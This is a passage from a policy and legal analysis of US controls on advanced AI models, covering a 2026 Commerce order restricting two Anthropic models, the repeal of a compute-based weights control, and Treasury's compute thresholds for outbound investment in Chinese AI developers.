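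Anthropic called the weakness narrow and the order disproportionate. It said its tests showed that other models could find the same software flaws, including weaker models of its own and an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. It also reported that CAISI had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the body that Kessler credited with assessing the risk thought well of the safeguards that the order called into question. But this is one party's account of a government office's opinion. Anthropic also summarised its own tests without reproducing Amazon's report, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the comparison too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic's position in an open letter on 14 June.

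Each side's version of what happened before the letter has some support. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have approved the model and changed their minds after Amazon's report.

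The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had good enough safeguards to be offered to the public. They disagreed less about the model's abilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

### The legal basis

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice of a licence requirement, and it was broader than any BIS had sent before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule.

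Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

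Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, though it was still in the regulations. He didn't need it, because section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. Enforcing the entry would also have meant reviving part of a rule that Commerce had disowned, and the entry did not cover remote use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as unavailable because BIS had rescinded the rule, and Rozenshtein also writes as if the rule had gone, but it had not been legally rescinded.

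Lawyers raised several objections to the grounds that Lutnick did use, including doubts about whether BIS can control a model at all. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify what the two models were necessary for. The firm regards his action as the first attempt to control a model itself rather than its weights or source code.

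The objection that mattered most to ordinary users was that using a model remotely is neither an export nor a release of its weights. BIS had advised three times since 2009 that remote access alone is not an export. For the control to cover a foreign national inside the United States, there must also be a "release" of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

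Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract part of a model's ability. Harvard Law Review rejects that argument because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more open to the government's case. He thought some of a model's answers could count as technology if they helped someone develop a controlled item such as a hacking tool. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block such answers. He also noted that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally covered this kind of access.

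The letter's worldwide scope is hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which names particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a licence requirement for every foreign person has no precedent. Commerce could answer that Anthropic cannot tell which of its users work for an intelligence service, but the same argument would justify a worldwide control on almost any online service with a military use.

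Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licence applications. That answer is more relevant to section 744.22 than to the emerging technology power, which the members had asked about.

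Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because the regulations do not cover software that is widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. But it fits poorly with the argument about access. If users never receive the model, Anthropic has neither released it to foreigners nor made it publicly available.

On these readings, Commerce had a good claim to control the weights, including their release to foreign engineers in San Francisco, but a weak claim to control what customers type into a chatbot. No court had settled the question when Lutnick lifted the control. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It regained access a week later, which left it with much less to seek in court.

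### Designation compared with the weights control

Under the weights control, a developer could have known before training a model that exporting it would require a licence, and companies had four months to prepare. Anthropic received its letter three days after the launch. According to the administration, there had been an earlier request, but nobody had published a standard that Anthropic or other developers could have tested their models against. The House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, and whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard.

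Lutnick's directive mostly concerned remote use, which the weights control did not restrict. The two differed because they were meant to address different dangers. A person who holds the weights can remove many of the safeguards and has little need of a clever prompt to get around them. The weakness that Amazon reported mattered because the public could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers. Tech Policy Press points out that frontier models are typically hosted on servers in the United States, so access to a capability crosses the border while the weights stay where they are.

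Lutnick's directive applied to one developer, whereas the weights control would have applied to all of them, including foreign developers that trained on US-controlled chips. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. The evidence is inconclusive, because the government also restrained OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, which it called a short-term step. No export control order requiring this has become public. The weights control did not treat everyone equally either,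 since BIS exempted open models and ranked recipients by country.

Designation was faster to impose and to lift. BIS took eighteen months to remove the weights control from its regulations, while Lutnick withdrew his order in eighteen days. For weights, however, a rule published in advance takes effect sooner than any letter. It applies before the first copy leaves the country, which matters because nobody can recall a copy. Anthropic could cut off remote access within hours, so the government could wait until the model was on sale before acting.

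A government that designates a model can look at what the model does, which should give a better fit than counting operations. The two Claude models share an underlying model, so their training totals must be nearly the same and no compute threshold could have separated them, yet one would answer requests that the other blocked. Lutnick did separate them on 26 June, although he freed the version with fewer safeguards first, because he could limit it to organisations he trusted.

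This advantage depends on the quality of the evaluation. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, Commerce singled out a model for capabilities that were widely available. If Sacks is right, Commerce stopped a serious danger that could not have been identified with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which is right.

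### Which effects the weights control could have produced

Anthropic's statements on the dispute do not mention how many operations it used to train the models. The table assumes that ECCN 4E091 covered the models and that BIS was enforcing it.

| Situation | Directive of 12 June | Weights control |
|---|---|---|
| A customer in Toronto uses the model over the internet | Licence required | No licence |
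| A French student in Boston does the same | Licence required | No licence |
| A permanent Anthropic employee from India works with the weights in San Francisco | Licence required | No licence, because of the staff waiver |
| A foreign contractor on a short assignment does the same | Licence required | Probably a licence |
| Anthropic stores a copy on its own server in Frankfurt | Licence required | Exception available, with security duties |
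| Anthropic gives a copy to a bank in Mumbai | Licence required | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| An American in Ohio uses the model | No licence, but access lost | No effect |

BIS could therefore have used the weights control to keep copies of the models from most foreign companies, but not to stop customers abroad from using them remotely. Americans lost access as a side effect that only a nationality test on remote use could cause. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the restriction on foreign nationals was most likely also a by-product, because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

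The other large difference was that Lutnick's first letter had no equivalent of the staff waiver in the weights control. Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### After the control was lifted

Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. No law required Anthropic to have the model approved. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 had only set up a voluntary arrangement that let developers give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted early users.

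Kessler linked the two at the July hearing. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. That warning means the voluntary process is not entirely voluntary. He expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

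Anthropic asked instead for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, which would also protect it from being singled out again. The House members asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish the technical parameters that concern the government. Commerce would then have a general threshold again, which it could base on measured cyber capability instead of training operations. It would still have to decide whether the threshold applied to weights or to remote use, and for remote use it would face the same doubts about its authority.

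The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 did not include these ideas. BIS did not remove the two provisions that Lutnick cited in June, so Commerce can still send another company the same kind of letter.

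## Where training compute still triggers rules that cross borders

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, but the US Treasury Department still considers the number of training operations when it decides which Chinese AI developers Americans may invest in. Its rule is the clearest remaining example of a compute threshold governing trade, investment or services between countries.

Other laws use training compute to decide which developers have duties within a particular market. For example, the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. An American company must comply if it offers such a model in the EU, but the Act does not restrict it from sending the model to Brazil or taking Japanese investment, as a cross-border rule might.

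### The outbound investment rule

Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025, eleven days before the Diffusion Rule. President Biden had ordered it in August 2023, reasoning that American investors often bring a company more than money, such as contacts and advice. So far it covers only China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The rule applies to Americans who buy a stake in a Chinese AI developer, make it a loan that can convert into shares, form a joint venture with it, or set up a new AI business in China. It also covers some investments in foreign funds that buy such stakes. Purchases of publicly traded shares are generally exempt, so the rule mostly affects venture capital and other private deals.

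Treasury bans some of these investments and requires investors to report others. It bans investment in a company whose AI system is designed or used for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, whatever the system's size. Investors must report stakes in developers of systems for certain other purposes, such as testing networks for weaknesses or controlling robots. Training compute alone can also trigger a ban or a reporting requirement. JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* gives the two limits for a ban, and LexBlog gives the lower limit for reporting.

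The table also gives the time and cost of reaching each limit on 1,000 H100s, at 35 percent utilisation and Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Training operations | Effect on a US investor | Days on 1,000 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 | Must notify Treasury | 3 | $120,000 to $240,000 |
| More than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned | 33 | $1.2 million to $2.4 million |
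| More than 10^25 | Banned | 331 | $12 million to $24 million |

A small start-up could afford the cheapest of these runs. The lower limit for biology applies to models trained on DNA or protein sequences, which have been much smaller than language models. ESM3, a large protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took just over 10^24 operations, so a limit of 10^25 would not have covered it. BIS's weights control had no separate limit for biology.

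### Why the limits are below 10^26

One commenter asked Treasury to restrict only investments in systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. When Treasury published its final rule in November 2024, that limit would probably have covered no company in China or anywhere else, since the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 came out three months later.

Treasury had offered three possible thresholds for notification, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and chose the lowest. The Treasury Department (2024) said it had considered how many publicly known Chinese models the rule would cover, and that 10^23 would include the lower end of the large models released up to then. It used training compute as the measure to be consistent with Executive Order 14110, but did not adopt that order's general threshold.

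BIS wanted to protect the best American models, so it set its threshold at the next generation of them. Treasury wanted to know about Chinese developers, which had less computing power, and to keep American investment out of the larger ones.

By Epoch's estimates, the final training runs of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, two of China's strongest models, used more compute than Treasury's general threshold for notification but less than its 10^25-operation threshold for a ban. Based on compute alone, an American fund could therefore buy a stake in either developer as long as it notified Treasury. The weights control similarly did not cover GPT-5.

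### How Treasury counts

Treasury's method of counting operations is simpler than BIS's and in some cases much stricter. A company that builds a system by combining several trained models adds up the operations for all of them and for the work of combining them. A company that transfers knowledge from one model to another counts the training of both. Treasury's method has no equivalent of BIS's ten percent test.

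Suppose a Chinese start-up trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and uses one percent of them to train on answers from GPT-5. The weights control would not have counted GPT-5's own training, because one percent is below its ten percent threshold. Treasury's method would seem to count all of it. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the total would be about 7.2 × 10^25. An investment in the start-up that would otherwise need only a notice would then be illegal.

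The BIS and Treasury rules also differ on models built on open weights. BIS excluded them unless the added training was large, while Treasury told developers to count the aggregate computing power behind any system "derived from" another. On that wording, a Chinese company that substantially modified Llama 3.1 405B and sold the result would be over the limit for a ban even if it added almost no computation, because Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Treasury exempted companies that fine-tune someone else's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use, unless the system is for one of the listed sensitive purposes.

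An exporter of weights usually knows how it trained its own model, but an investor has to find out from someone else, and the Chinese start-up in the example may not know how many operations went into GPT-5 either. Treasury expects a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include asking the company for contractual assurances. It may treat an investor that doesn't make one as having known what the inquiry would have revealed. Nixon Peabody (2024) points out that investors could not submit a deal for clearance or obtain an advisory opinion. An investor that learns after the deal of a fact that would have brought the deal under the rule must still report it.

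Treasury did not publish a list of covered companies. It argued that any list would soon be out of date, would miss young companies, and would encourage companies to restructure to avoid being listed.

### Companies outside China

The rule also reaches some companies based in third countries. If a Singaporean holding company has a stake in a Beijing AI lab, and the lab accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses, Treasury treats the holding company as it would the lab. The percentages are not added together, so the holding company is not covered if the lab accounts for 20 percent of its revenue and 31 percent of its capital spending.

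Some commenters objected that Treasury's rule reached beyond US borders, but its reach was much narrower than that of BIS's rule on weights. Under Treasury's rule, a French company with no Chinese owners or subsidiaries can train a model with 10^27 operations on Nvidia chips and accept unlimited American investment. Under BIS's section 734.9(l), the model's weights would have come under US jurisdiction because of the chips.

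### The 2025 statute and the 2026 proposal

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act required Treasury to issue new regulations within 450 days, by 13 March 2027, but did not immediately change the existing ones, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered. Treasury says Maduro's government no longer exists, so the entry for Venezuela has no current effect.

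Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026. For AI, they would drop all the compute limits and the tests for military and other purposes, as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains. They would instead ban covered investments in any covered company that develops any AI system, including companies that build on someone else's model, if they enhance or extend what it can do. An American fund could no longer buy a private stake in DeepSeek by filing a notice. It also could not back a three-person company in Shenzhen that had never trained a model but sold an agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) built on one.

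Treasury's reason, which is directly relevant to the weights control, was that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* adds that Treasury pointed to other ways of improving a model, such as synthetic data and new post-training techniques. Those developments had let GPT-5 score higher than GPT-4.5 with a sixth of the compute.

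BIS removed ECCN 4E091 four weeks later, without giving a reason specific to weights. BIS said that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule that removed it. Treasury's explanation in October is therefore the closest thing to an official reason for abandoning the 10^26 threshold, though neither Treasury nor Commerce linked that explanation to the removal.

Dropping the compute threshold had opposite effects at the two agencies. A threshold limits a rule to some models, so without one an agency can restrict all models or none. BIS stopped controlling weights by training compute, while Treasury proposes to ban investment in nearly all Chinese AI companies.

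The proposal may still change. According to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), the Act lets Treasury set technical limits and does not require a flat ban, and the choice is likely to draw many comments. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) invites comments until 7 December. The present limits apply until the new regulations take effect, and the new regulations will not apply retroactively.

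The proposed exemption for small investments would not help with AI. Holland & Knight's detailed account of the proposal says the exemption is limited to investments that need only a notice, a category that would no longer exist for AI. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press story, leaves out this limit and describes the rule as applying only above $50,000.

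### Why the investment rule lasted longer

The Trump administration inherited both rules in January 2025. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule in four months and kept the investment rule, which Congress then strengthened. The investment rule most likely survived because it had fewer powerful opponents.

The investment rule burdens American investors, especially those who put private money into Chinese technology. Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI in the first 21 months. It also made clear that selling a product or service to a Chinese AI company does not by itself bring the seller under the rule. Chip makers and cloud companies, which led the campaign against the Diffusion Rule, therefore did not need to oppose the investment rule.

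Investors did object, but they asked for adjustments to the rule. The US-China Business Council (2024) asked Treasury for clearer definitions and suggested an exception for small ownership stakes. Companies with an interest in China were also in a weak position in Washington. Nvidia and Microsoft could argue that limits on Poland or India would send customers to Huawei, but a venture fund can't easily argue that its investment in a Beijing start-up keeps business away from China.

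The target also mattered, since even the harshest critics of the Diffusion Rule accepted controls on China. Covington (2025) saw bipartisan consensus for restricting investment by statute. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) contrasts Treasury's "uncharacteristically broad prohibitions" with the administration's otherwise hands-off approach to technology controls.

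Allied governments had little reason to object, because the rule did not rank them or limit what their companies could buy. Treasury's 2024 draft had an exception for deals involving people from countries whose own investment rules adequately addressed US security concerns, according to *Treasury Issues Draft Regulations for Outbound Investment Security Program*. The European Commission moved in the same direction in January 2025, recommending that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology.

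Treasury has also enforced the investment rule. It fined a US company $200,000, more than twice the $92,500 that a subsidiary had invested in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it. The Associated Press dates the fine to July 2026, and A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 October.

None of this is evidence that the compute limits worked well. Treasury kept the programme and now proposes to remove the limits.

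### The proposal on cloud providers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule for computing services with a trigger based on training compute. American companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the Commerce Department when a transaction with one of them could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

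Executive Order 14110 had directed Commerce to require these reports. The order set thresholds of 10^26 operations and a minimum cluster size, to apply until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. BIS did not include a number in its proposal and planned to publish the conditions separately.

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate executive order, issued in January 2021, on foreign misuse of American cloud services, so BIS could have gone ahead with those alone.

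A reporting duty would have been much lighter than the weights control. Providers would have had to tell the government about training runs but would not have needed permission for them, and customers could have taken the weights back to their own countries. The duty might also have covered large training runs that foreign customers carried out in American data centres, which section 744.24 does not cover.

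The proposal had the same weakness as other counts by outsiders, because a provider often can't tell what its customer's chips are doing.

### Other governments and the multilateral regimes

In January 2025, no other government was known to control the export of model weights based on the number of operations used to train them. None is known to have adopted such a control since, though a government can add an entry to its control list without much publicity.

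The natural place for a shared control would be the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member applies the lists under its own law. New entries require consensus and Russia is a member, which has become a serious obstacle since it invaded Ukraine.

The United States and some of its allies have responded by adopting matching national controls outside the Arrangement. In September 2024, BIS added controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment and dropped the licence requirement for many exports of these items to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. When BIS controlled model weights four months later, it chose the countries for the AIA exception itself, and an ally left off the list could not join it by controlling its own developers' weights.

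China restricts exports of some AI technology based on what the technology does. In August 2020, it added technology for recommending personalised content to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. That restriction does not depend on training compute. A recommendation system can be commercially valuable even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold would not have served China's purpose.

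The weights control was weak from the start because other countries had no equivalent. If a British company had trained a closed model on chips outside US jurisdiction, no compute rule would have required it to get a licence to export the model. The gap was small while nearly all large models were trained on American chips, but it would have grown with every large training run on Huawei hardware.

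### What was lost with the weights control

The United States arguably lost almost nothing by repealing the control. BIS never enforced it, few models had passed 10^26 operations when it took effect, and developers already guarded their best weights for commercial reasons. When Commerce wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on other powers even though ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations, which is some evidence for this view.

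This argument judges the control by the period in which it mattered least. Epoch projected that many more models would pass 10^26 by 2030. Some of those will be open, and others may be weaker than models trained with less compute, but the control would have covered far more models in 2028 than in 2025. Commerce's choice in June is also weak evidence, because Commerce mainly wanted to stop foreigners from using the models remotely, which the weights control did not restrict. The control was never enforced, so we can learn very little from its record about what enforcement would have achieved.

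A more pessimistic view is that the United States gave up a working precedent for regulating models abroad. BIS had defined weights as an item that a government can control, and had found a way to claim jurisdiction over weights trained in France or Japan. A government that later wanted to stop a dangerous model from spreading could have used these tools instead of having to invent them in a crisis.

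"Working" claims too much, however. No court ruled on BIS's theory that a data centre is a plant, and section 734.9(l) referred to the wrong review policy. The precedent shows that an agency can write such a rule, but not that foreign developers will obey it. Anyone can still copy the regulation's text after the repeal. BIS gave no sign that it had come to doubt its legal theory, and it kept the worldwide chip rule on which the theory was modelled.

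The United States probably lost some credibility. If BIS issued a similar rule in 2029, foreign developers might reasonably wait to see whether it lasted, because BIS dropped the first one two days before anyone had to comply. Allied governments would also remember how BIS had ranked them.

One could also argue that compute survived the repeal as a trigger, but for rules on other things. BIS now limits the computing power that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies, and Treasury uses training operations to classify Chinese companies for American investors. On this view, regulators learned to apply the measure to hardware and deals, where they could check it, and stopped applying it to files that anyone can copy.

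This describes BIS fairly well, but TPP measures chip speed, not training operations. BIS had also been controlling chips by their performance since 2022, so the hardware limits continue a policy older than the weights control. The investment rule is a better example because its limits are set in training operations, but those limits will also disappear in 2027 if Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged.
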